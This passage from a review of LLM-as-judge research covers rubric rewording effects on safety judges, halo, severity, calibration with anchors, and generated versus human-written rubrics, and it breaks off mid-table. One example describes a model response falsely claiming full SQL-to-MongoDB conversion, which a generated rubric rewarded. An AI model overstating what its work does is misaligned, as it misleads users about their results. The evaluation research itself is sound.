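The opposite failure occurs when someone rewords a rubric without changing its meaning and the verdict changes. The main evidence Chen, Han and colleagues cite for this in their survey of rubrics comes from AI safety, not writing. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked judges whether an AI agent's recorded actions complied with a written safety policy, which served as the rubric.

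Each new version of the policy had restructured sentences, equivalent phrases ("is prohibited from" instead of "must not"), or exceptions moved into a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each version kept the same force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and risk threshold.

Verdicts can vary even when the prompt is identical, so the researchers ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which those verdicts disagreed. For comparison, they also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

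| Judge | Released | Disagreement on identical reruns | Extra changes after rewording | Changes from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 2026 | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Switching from strict to lenient criteria changed 516 verdicts across the five judges, and all but one moved from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should have. This is good evidence that the judges follow the criteria. However, the share of verdicts that changed differed widely between judges, so some probably reacted too little or too much.

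In Weng and colleagues' study, the lenient policy changed at least 32% of verdicts for every judge, while no type of rewording changed more than 10.4% beyond the rerun noise. These figures do not support their conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength".

The smaller effect still matters in a close comparison. Moving the exceptions to the front changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts and 6.4% of Claude Haiku's. Rewording also affected different judges on mostly different records. For any two judges, both changed their verdicts on fewer than a fifth of the records where either did, so a developer could not fix the problem by finding one wording that suits every model.

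GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest judge in the study, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than on identical reruns. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", partly because 31% of its changes occurred on clear cases after an equivalent rewording. But the inconsistency already present on identical reruns could explain those changes.

Other results suggest that the effect can be larger. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work by Ding and colleagues, who found that edits that preserved the criteria could shift a judge's preferences by up to 27.9%. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a verdict on one criterion can also change with the other criteria in the prompt.

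### The same texts under different rubrics, with newer judges

In October 2026, Asgari and colleagues tested three much newer judges, the 5.5 versions of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. In the main task, the judges graded 72 reports on security weaknesses in 12 simulated computer networks. The researchers had planted the weaknesses, so they knew which reports were correct. They then graded the same reports with different checklists, and a report had to meet every item to pass.

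The three judges passed between 96% and 100% of the correct reports when they used six checks that a researcher wrote for each network, but between 0% and 4% when they used 12 checks that Opus wrote. Opus had added requirements that were not in the original task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. The judges applied those requirements and failed reports that were correct by the original standard.

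Adding a criterion also changed which flaws the judges detected. When Sonnet gave an overall verdict without a checklist, it passed every report that had missed a planted weakness. When it used the six checks, it rejected all of these reports. Without a checklist, Haiku passed 83% of them and Opus passed 75%.

This is strong evidence that newer judges can follow a rubric closely, at least when the criteria concern whether a report contains specific content. Judging whether a story's ending feels earned requires more interpretation. The judges also differed sharply when the rubric gave them more discretion. On a general 1-to-5 scale where only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56% and Opus 79%.

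The format of a rubric affected the verdicts in a second task, which used news summaries and answers to questions. Human annotators had already marked which responses were faithful to their sources. Sonnet passed 41% of the faithful responses when it had to answer ten checks separately, but 75% when it read the same ten checks as one paragraph. In the list format, Sonnet failed about half of the faithful answers to questions on a single check, which prohibited conclusions beyond what the source directly supported. Those answers combined information from several passages, and the annotators had accepted this. A single "No" failed a response in the list format, while the paragraph let Sonnet weigh a borderline inference against the rest of the answer.

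## Scoring several criteria, and what a score level means

An evaluator that reads its rubric can still misuse it. It may show a halo effect, where one general impression leads it to give a text similar marks on every criterion. It may also judge each quality well but use the scale differently from the people who set the standard, giving a 2 where they would give a 3. Studies of human examiners have found both problems, and researchers have begun to apply the methods from those studies to LLM judges.

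### Why correlated scores do not prove halo

Halo, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in human ratings in 1920, makes scores on different criteria rise and fall together. But even a perfectly accurate marker's scores would be correlated, because students who argue well also tend to write grammatical sentences. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score student essays on five criteria. The average correlation between criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across judges and was 0.64 in the human marks. These figures alone don't show how much of the correlation comes from halo rather than from the students' abilities.

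The mix of texts also affects the correlations between criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (*When Judgment Becomes Noise*, 2025) studied four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. For each question, the judge compared a model's answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria exceeded 0.93, so ranking the models by one criterion gave almost the same order as ranking them by another. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges could not meaningfully distinguish the criteria. But the models ranged from GPT-4 down to OPT-125M, a tiny model that Meta released in 2022. OPT-125M's answers would be poor on nearly every criterion, and a few such models can raise the correlations even without a halo effect.

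*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier paper led by Feuer, looked for the underlying dimensions in 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o on the same benchmark. Correctness, completeness and style closely followed a single dimension, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1. Conciseness and safety barely followed it (−0.10 and 0.10), so GPT-4o was not simply repeating one score across all five criteria. The link between correctness and style is still suspicious because a false answer can be well written, but it could also arise because better models tend to improve on both.

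### Predicting a verdict from the judge's own scores

Feuer and colleagues also tested whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its criterion scores. In a single reply, each judge scored the five criteria and then gave an overall verdict, always on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The researchers fitted the regression

o_i = β₀ + β₁f_i1 + β₂f_i2 + … + β₅f_i5 + ε_i.

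Here o_i is the overall verdict in comparison i, f_i1 to f_i5 are the judge's five criterion scores, and the weights β are the same for every comparison. The last term, ε_i, is the part of the verdict that the scores do not predict. The share of variance explained is

R² = 1 − Σ(o_i − ô_i)² / Σ(o_i − ō)²,

where ô_i is the predicted verdict and ō is the average verdict. An R² of 1 means that the criterion scores determine the verdict exactly, and an R² of 0 means that they don't help to predict it. A second version of the regression adds squares and products of the scores, in case a judge combines its criteria in a more complicated way. The table gives the higher of the two results.

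| Judge | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

Even a faithful judge could score well below 1, so the lowest figures may be less alarming than they look. Judges were prompted to decide how much each criterion mattered for each task, but the regression uses one set of weights for all 500 questions. Suppose half the questions depend only on correctness and half only on style, and a judge weights the criteria accordingly. If the two scores vary equally and independently, the best single formula gives each a weight of one half and explains only 50% of the variance.

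However, if the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the same formula explains 95%, because it hardly matters which score the judge uses. So changing weights can't explain the lowest results if the correlations above 0.93 hold for individual answers and not just for each model's average. Formatting may also have distorted those results, because the researchers' program couldn't extract scores from 13% to 17% of the replies DeepSeek gave without reasoning and recorded them as ties.

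A high R² doesn't rule out a halo effect. If one impression determined all five scores and the verdict, the regression would fit perfectly. R² measures how consistent a judge's verdict is with its own scores, and those scores may be wrong.

In its last step, Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into one rating per model. The regression explained 99.8% of the variance in these ratings, which Feuer and colleagues take as a sign that the ranking hides the judges' inconsistency. They may be right, but averaging over 500 questions also removes random error, and five weights can easily fit the ratings of about a dozen models.

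*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) turns the measure into an estimate of bias, √(1 − R²). It attributes high values mostly to "structural weaknesses in the benchmark design" and less to the failures of a particular judge. This reading is more cautious than the 2025 paper's and fits the problem with the weights better.

### How judges compare with human raters

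Sunkavalli's audit is a better test of halo because it accounts for each essay's quality. Sunkavalli also preregistered it, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The main collection contains 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, whose rubric has five criteria worth up to 200 points each. Another 1,400 essays come from ASAP, an English collection from a 2012 scoring competition. Two trained raters marked every ASAP essay.

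The audit uses a statistical model from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model, to predict the score each judge should give:

log(P_k / P_k−1) = θ − α − δ − τ_k.

P_k is the probability of giving level k, θ is the quality of the essay, α is the judge's severity, δ is the difficulty of the criterion and τ_k is the difficulty of reaching level k. (The full model has another term for repeated runs.) Sunkavalli subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones and correlated the differences across criteria. Suppose the model predicts that an essay will get 120 points for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives it 160 for both. If the judge's scores for each essay usually differ from the predictions in the same direction on every criterion, the correlation is high, which suggests halo.

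The preregistered plan compared the judges' halo on ENEM with the human raters' halo on two sets of ASAP essays, because ENEM has only one set of human marks. The judges' halo averaged 0.26 and the humans' 0.15, which just met the preregistered standard for saying the judges had more halo. But the two groups marked different essays, in different languages, under different rubrics. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges mark the ASAP essays on the same traits as the human raters and fitted one statistical model to everyone's marks.

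| Comparison | Judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Judges on ENEM, humans on ASAP | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7; 0.26 on set 8 |
| Everyone on ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Everyone on ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the matched comparison, no judge had more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set, and most had less than both human raters. The result reversed mainly because the human figures rose sharply, even though the human marks were the same as before. The judges' figures changed little overall.

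One likely reason is that the model estimates an essay's quality from all the raters together. With eleven judges and only two people, the estimate mostly reflects the judges' opinion. When the people think better of an essay than the judges do, their marks exceed the predictions on several traits at once, which looks like halo. The matched comparison may therefore exaggerate human halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges running the check only after seeing the first result. The audit gives no good evidence that judges show more halo than trained raters, but it doesn't establish that they show less.

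### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once

A judge can score every criterion in one reply or answer a separate request for each. Sunkavalli compared the two methods on 125 ENEM essays with six of the cheaper judges. Separate requests cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. Scoring the criteria together must therefore cause some of the halo, however much halo people show.

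Reducing the halo effect does not necessarily make marks more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three inexpensive 2026 models as judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They ran each judge both ways on nine sets of human-graded texts, including chemistry answers, medical advice, chatbot dialogues and essays. In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the two methods' accuracies were within 5 percentage points of each other.

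Only four comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Grading the whole rubric at once made Luna and Gemini about 6 points more accurate on essays by English learners. It made Luna 5.3 points less accurate on long answers to general questions and Gemini 4.5 points less accurate on chatbot replies.

Both judges marked the learner essays too harshly, and grading the whole rubric at once made them slightly less harsh. The gains on these essays therefore don't show that a judge distinguishes criteria better when it sees them together. Luna's marks averaged 1.28 levels below the human ones when it graded each criterion separately and 1.05 levels below when it graded them together. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion, where it had been least harsh.

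Scoring each criterion in a separate request took 4.9 times as many requests as scoring them together but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because most of the cost comes from the reasoning and explanations a judge writes for each criterion either way. The extra cost is easiest to justify when someone will use the individual scores, for instance to tell a student what to improve. Separate scoring may matter less when the goal is to rank models, since Feuer and colleagues found that it changed models' ratings dramatically but left their order largely the same.

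### Why a description does not fix a level

The learner essays come from the ELLIPSE collection, whose rubric has five levels. For grammar, the level descriptions differ mainly in a few words: errors "throughout", "many" errors, "some" errors, "minimal" errors, and "few or no errors". They don't state how many errors count as "some". Human raters learn this in training by marking essays from the same population, English learners in grades 8 to 12. A judge that receives only the descriptions has to interpret "some" by another standard, perhaps one drawn from professional writing.

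Rao and Callison-Burch gave their judges ELLIPSE's own level descriptions but no graded examples. They also tested two *decision models*, Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The table shows results for 258 essays, each scored on six traits. The reference marks are averages of two raters' scores, rounded to a whole level.

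| Grader | Average distance from the reference | Exact agreement | Exact agreement after raising every mark one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | −1.28 levels | 14.1% | 46.8% |
| Gemini | −0.77 levels | 29.8% | 59.6% |
| Jev | −1.25 levels | 13.4% | 50.4% |
| Decider | −0.46 levels | 47.1% | 45.6% |

The two human raters gave exactly the same level 51.4% of the time. Raising every mark by one level brought Luna and Jev close to that figure and put Gemini above it, so much of their error came from where they placed the essays on the scale. Rao and Callison-Burch chose this shift after seeing the answers, so it helps explain the error but is not a ready-made correction. Their rule of rounding averages such as 2.5 up accounts for 0.23 of a level in every offset, far too little to explain offsets of a level or more.

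Shifting a judge's scores can't separate essays that it scored the same. On grammar, Luna put 192 of the 258 essays at level 1, which the human raters used only once in 516 ratings. Raising all 192 to level 2 would still leave them tied.

The judges came closest to the raters on cohesion, where the descriptions name features a reader can find in the text, such as transitional words. The LLM judges and Jev matched the reference 36% to 45% of the time on cohesion, compared with 0.4% to 19% on grammar. This fits the idea that applying vague level descriptions depends on training, although the two traits differ in other ways.

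Topical-Chat and PersonaChat, two collections of chatbot replies, provide a stronger comparison because their rubrics use identical wording for how engaging a reply is. On Topical-Chat, raters gave the top mark 35% of the time, and the LLM judges and Jev were at most 0.31 levels too low on average. On PersonaChat, raters gave the top mark 59% of the time, and the same judges were 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low. Raising all the judges' marks by one level increased their exact agreement with raters on PersonaChat from at most 27% to at least 69%, but reduced it on Topical-Chat. The raters may have judged each reply against others in the same collection. The collections also differ in content: Topical-Chat replies draw on supplied facts, and the rubric's top level mentions interesting facts.

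Decider is an important exception. It read the same ELLIPSE descriptions without examples, and in a different question format it matched the reference 51.0% of the time, almost as often as the two raters matched each other. ELLIPSE is not among the training sources its developers list. So a model can place learner essays correctly without graded examples, though nobody has explained how Decider does it. Rao and Callison-Burch also inferred the missing conventions from the judges' errors, and they present the explanation as exploratory. The judges might simply be reluctant to give high marks, and the rubric's description of level 5 as "native-like" may also have made them stricter.

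A judge's score is sometimes correct when it is lower than the human one. On a test of factual accuracy, two of three human raters gave the top level, "entirely accurate", to an answer that wrongly says an SD card needs no power supply. All the judges scored it lower, as the level descriptions require.

### Severity

*Severity* is a grader's general tendency to give lower marks than a reference. Sunkavalli's judges differed greatly in severity on the ENEM essays, which have total scores from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B's marks were 30 points above the human marks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's were 189 points below them. The human marks are an uncertain baseline because they came from online essay-correction services that published little about their markers, but the 219-point gap between the two judges doesn't depend on that baseline.

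Correlation doesn't show this gap because it ignores constant differences. All 12 judges' correlations with the human marks were between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 3.3 (0.50) and Sonnet 4.6 (0.53) look almost the same by that measure, but they would fail very different numbers of students.

On ASAP, the two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was 15% to 33%. The judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters' on a measure that adjusts for group size, which matters because 11 judges will have a wider range than two people. All 11 judges marked more harshly than the human raters on all four sets of ASAP essays, which is consistent with the ELLIPSE results.

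Judges' severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. On ENEM, the judges averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below for the strongest fifth. Some of this may be a statistical artifact. If human marks contain random errors, many of the highest-marked essays will have been marked too high by chance, and any independent grader will tend to score those lower. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli used one ASAP rater's marks to sort the essays and the other's to measure the judges' errors. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last. Where it holds, adding the same number of points to every essay will not correct the scores, because the judges are too generous to weak writers and too harsh on strong ones.

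### When the model or the scale changes

Updating a judge model can change how severely it grades, even when its name and rubric stay almost the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays.

| Change of judge | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
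| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two exams would see its students' average fall by 133 points even if their writing stayed the same. The changes have no consistent direction, so a developer can't predict the next one from the last. Agreement with human marks also changed clearly in four of the five pairs, though Sunkavalli had expected it to stay steady while severity shifted. All the judges ran on Amazon's hosting platform, so changes to the platform may have contributed.

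The numbers on the scale matter too, at least for some tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate single sentences for sentiment and toxicity. They used four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, and 0 to 100) and converted all the results to the 1-to-7 scale. Changing only the scale shifted bias (the difference between a judge's average rating and the human average) by as much as 0.93 points.

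That was the extreme case, and the average shift was 0.19 points for toxicity and 0.06 for sentiment. Most of the toxicity effect came from the −3 to 3 scale, and without that scale the average toxicity shift was 0.07. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges treat zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. A judge might give a harmless sentence a 0 because it contains no toxicity, although the correct score is −3, and the 0 then converts to a 4 out of 7.

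A writing rubric that runs from −2 to 2 could lead to the same misreading, though ratings of single sentences can't show how large the effect would be for essays. The scale also affected how the judges ranked. On sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three with the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth with the 0-to-100 scale.

### What graded examples and calibration recover

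Graded examples might do for a judge what training does for human raters, but the evidence is limited. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that their longest prompts, which included scored examples, reduced the average bias on toxicity from 0.21 to 0.12 points but made almost no difference on sentiment, where the judges were already accurate. Those prompts also described each level and gave a reasoning procedure, so the study doesn't show how much the examples contributed. Rao and Callison-Burch propose rerunning ELLIPSE with a sample essay for each level, which would directly test whether examples help.

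*Calibration* corrects the scores after the judge has given them. It requires *anchors*, texts that both people and the judge have scored. The simplest method adds the average difference between the two sets of scores:

corrected score = judge's score + (human average on the anchors − judge's average on the anchors).

*Linear equating* also rescales the judge's scores so that their spread matches that of the human scores. Sunkavalli tested both methods on ENEM essays that were not anchors.

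| Calibration | Typical error, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Average difference, 10 anchors | 167 |
| Average difference, 30 anchors | 162 |
| Average difference, 100 anchors | 160 |
| Linear equating, 100 anchors | 154 |

Ten anchors gave about three quarters of the improvement that 100 gave with the same method. Most of the error remained, because calibration corrects how harshly a judge scores overall but not its errors on particular essays. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge doesn't help much either, since it makes the score more consistent without bringing it closer to the human one. Some of the remaining error comes from the human marks, which are not perfectly reliable.

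Measured against the human marks, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays when the pass mark was 600 points. Calibration with 100 anchors cut this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed 16%. About a quarter of the essays were still wrongly passed or failed, so a school could not safely let this judge decide which essays pass.

Anchors also help detect a change of model version. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new models would usually reveal four of the five shifts in the table of updates. The smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

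A correction made for one rubric may not work for another. When Sunkavalli replaced ENEM's five criteria with a single overall score, the judges' severity on the same essays changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks. Rewording the English rubric also changed which judges were harshest. If every writing task has its own rubric, an evaluator may therefore need new anchors for each one before its absolute scores can be interpreted. Comparing drafts under the same rubric is less demanding, because an error that is the same for both doesn't change which one wins.

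## Criteria and priorities that the rubric leaves out

A judge can follow its rubric, use the scale correctly and still reach a poor verdict because the rubric is incomplete. If the rubric lacks a criterion that matters for the task, the judge has to add it or grade without it. If the rubric lists the right criteria but gives no priorities, the judge has to decide which ones count most when they conflict. In the tests so far, missing criteria have reduced judges' accuracy much more than missing weights have. But missing priorities are harder to notice, because a judge can pick a winner without stating the priorities it assumed.

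### What a human rubric adds

To measure the effect of missing criteria, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) drew 1,147 pairs of responses from existing preference datasets for *RubricBench*. Expert annotators wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no checks for each prompt, without seeing either response. They included requirements that the prompt only implies, such as rest breaks and accessible routes when it asks for a walking tour for elderly visitors. Two worked on each prompt independently, and a senior reviewer merged their rubrics, keeping only the criteria the two annotators agreed on.

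Seven judges then chose between the responses with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves from the prompt, and with the human rubric.

| Judge | Released | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2025 | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
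| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 2026 | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Writing their own rubrics helped all seven judges, but most gained only 2 to 7 points. The human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. The judges could therefore apply many criteria that they had left out of their own rubrics. They were also clearly using the rubrics, unlike the small judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested, which seldom changed its verdict when a criterion was reversed.

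The benchmark probably overstates the benefit of a rubric, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that tend to mislead judges. In some pairs, the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, or had neater formatting or a more confident tone. In others, judge models had made at least two reasoning errors when comparing the responses. A judge that favours length and polish will do worse than guessing on such pairs, as DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini did. On an ordinary mix of pairs, judges would do better without a rubric, so adding one would help them less.

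The domains are also a limitation, because none is devoted to long writing. General chat makes up 36.5% of the pairs, coding 23.9%, scientific and mathematical reasoning 23.8%, instruction following 8.8% and safety 7.0%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no checks may not capture quality in creative work.

### What the generated rubrics missed

Zhang and colleagues compared the rubrics from five generation methods with the human-written ones. The generated rubrics covered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. The paper calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations, but some may be sensible checks that the annotators left out. CheckEval, the method with the best coverage, starts from broad criteria that people wrote.

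Generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four generated rubrics per prompt and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was 75.4% with only two of the human checks, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

In one example, a user asks for generic Java code to convert queries from SQL, a standard database language, into queries for the MongoDB database, and wants it "to handle all the cases". Under the human rubric, a good response should admit that this is unrealistic, define the queries it supports and write code for those. The generated rubric required the code to handle all cases and to use particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned. One response claimed to handle everything but was only a partial converter, while another explained the problem and offered a limited version. The generated rubric favoured the misleading response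 over the honest one, contrary to the human rubric.

Another user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded a response that asked for the rate, while the generated rubric rewarded one that assumed 3% and did the calculation. In both cases, the generated rubric treated an impossible or incomplete request as if it could be answered as written. Writing briefs can be impossible or incomplete too, for instance when a client wants a 200-word summary that explains forty findings in detail.

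The safety pairs had a similar problem. Gemini 3 Flash judged only 25% to 29% of them correctly, depending on the method, when it used rubrics it had generated itself. It judged 89% to 91% correctly with human rubrics, which specified when a response should refuse.

### Producing criteria and choosing among them

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, argue that models can produce the right criteria but have trouble picking them out. They studied due diligence, in which lawyers and other advisers check a company's documents before a deal. Each of the four test tasks included 5 to 17 documents, and senior practitioners wrote 58 to 73 criteria for each report.

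GPT-5.6 Sol generated between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task, and these covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria on average. Because a rubric with 400 items is too long to be practical, the researchers ranked the candidates and measured how many expert criteria the top ones covered. They compared this ranking with one that used the experts' rubric as an answer key.

| Criteria kept | Coverage with the automatic ranking | Coverage with the answer key |
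|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

The automatic ranking scores each candidate criterion by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool. It therefore favours criteria that the model generated repeatedly, and the top 60 can contain several versions of the same one. A rare but important criterion ends up near the bottom. The researchers also had a language model prune the list in two other ways, but both worsened the balance of coverage and relevance.

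The 53-point gap at 60 criteria overstates what better selection could recover, because no practical method could match a ranking that uses the answer key. When asked once for a complete rubric, with no stated limit on length, the same model covered an average of 78% of the expert criteria across the three types of task. This suggests that the 35% reflects a weak ranking formula at least as much as a general difficulty with selection. The same model also decided which criteria matched, and no person checked its decisions.

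The result seems to contradict RubricBench, where the generators missed about half the human criteria or more. The tasks may explain the difference. Many due diligence criteria come straight from the documents, such as one requiring the summary to include a total contract value of $43.2 million. A model can find such criteria by searching systematically. When Karkehabadi and colleagues had the model search by contract provision, by names that recur across documents, or by stated fact, each kind of search raised coverage by 6 to 10 points. Generating more criteria with the existing searches added at most 1.5 points. But no document contains the RubricBench criterion that a request to "handle all the cases" is unrealistic, so selection can't be the only problem on that benchmark.

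*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) reports better results for generated criteria. Five models wrote rubrics for four standard datasets. When the models were given no examples, an average of 87% of their criteria for chatbot replies matched human ones, compared with 91% for dialogue and 61% and 73% for two summarization datasets. But each rubric applied to a whole dataset, so it mostly needed broad qualities such as coherence and fluency. The percentages also measure the share of generated criteria that appear in the human rubric, so a model could score 100% while missing most of the human criteria.

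### Improving generated rubrics

Models write better rubrics when they can see how experts graded similar tasks. Dhole (2026) tested this in *RubricRAG* on HealthBench, which has physician-written rubrics. One query is from a woman in labour at a rural health post that cannot perform surgery. The physicians' rubric rewards specific steps for particular complications, such as massaging the uterus after heavy bleeding, and penalizes advice to perform manoeuvres she could not do on herself while in labour. Given only the query, Qwen3-14B wrote mostly general criteria, such as recommending an immediate transfer and listing warning signs.

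Dhole then gave the model physicians' rubrics for similar queries. The share of physician criteria with no close match in the generated rubric fell from 56% to 41%, and the rank correlation between scores from the generated rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55. However, the new rubrics had more redundant criteria. For example, one criterion might reward advising a transfer while another penalized failing to advise it, so the same advice counted twice.

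Rubrics written from the question alone had made GPT-4o less accurate on JudgeBench, but Shen and colleagues found that rubrics written by a model that could also see eight sample responses raised its accuracy to 66.8%, 11 points higher than with no rubric. Their method then improves the rubric further by splitting any criterion that more than two of the eight samples satisfy into narrower ones. It then removes duplicates and any criterion that favours a response from Llama 3 8B, a weak model, over one from GPT-4o. For writing, this last filter could remove valid criteria, because the weaker model's response may sometimes be better in one respect, such as concision. JudgeBench tests correctness, so it would not reveal this problem.

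Adding criteria can make a rubric worse until the bad ones are removed. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a method that adds criteria and then prunes them. In a medical example, the correlation with scores from an expert rubric started at 0.61, fell to 0.42 after the method added criteria, and rose to 0.93 after it pruned them. Some of the discarded criteria had rewarded hedging over clarity. In a second example, the correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.53 and then rose to 0.68. The first example used only eight responses, so the exact figures mean little, but both examples followed the same pattern.

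Other methods draw criteria from experts' responses to actual texts. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) learns criteria from experts' margin comments on drafts. Repeated refinement covered more of the reference criteria but introduced more inappropriate ones in some domains, and overall agreement improved in four of six domains. The more conservative method in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) starts with an existing rubric and adds a criterion only where experts' critiques reveal a gap.

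### When people revise their criteria while grading

Rubrics can be incomplete because people often don't know all their criteria until they see the texts. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) had nine industry practitioners test a tool for building automatic graders. The tool suggested criteria, and the participants marked outputs as good or bad. They revised their criteria as they graded, and some changed earlier grades. The researchers named this *criteria drift*.

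They conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging the outputs. A study of nine people working on one task can't establish such a general claim, but the observation has influenced later tools. *iRULER* (2026) lets writers draft a rubric, apply it to a text, revise the rubric, and grade the text again. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which builds scoring rules by looking for what texts with the same score have in common and what separates them from texts with other scores.

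Drift also affects evaluators tuned to past human grades, because the grades may no longer reflect what people want. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) studied this in a system that generates research ideas. The researchers aligned the system with one round of human ratings, then used control ideas to estimate how far the raters' standards had shifted by the next round.

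Researchers disagree about when to write a rubric. Zhang and colleagues hid the responses from their annotators because someone who already had a favourite could write criteria to justify it. Shankar and colleagues' findings suggest that this precaution will leave some criteria out. One compromise is to develop the rubric on sample texts, finalize it, and then grade every text with the final version, including any that people marked under an earlier one. This would catch problems that appear in the samples and make it harder to tailor the rubric to a favoured response.

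### When a complete rubric does not decide

Even with human rubrics, the best judges on RubricBench were wrong about 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe four kinds of error:

- **Treating a requirement as optional.** A judge noted that a response lacked the complete replacement code the rubric required, but chose it for its better explanation.
- **Reweighting the criteria.** A rubric required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. Neither response met the quarterback requirement, so the judge chose the one that met more of the other checks.
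- **Adding a criterion.** Two answers about hydration passed every check, and the judge broke the tie with a health consideration that wasn't in the rubric.
- **Failing to reject.** A judge chose code because it compiled, although it left out the conversion the user had asked for.

The paper treats all four errors as mistakes in applying a correct rubric. That fits the missing code, but some of the others come from priorities the rubric left out. The hydration rubric included no basis for choosing. The quarterback rubric had no weights, so counting the satisfied checks was a reasonable guess about what its writer wanted.

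Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, study this problem directly. In their main example, a user asks how to get to campus. Response A says that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Response B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four criteria and allows a range of weightings, with these two at the extremes:

| Criterion | A | B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
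|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
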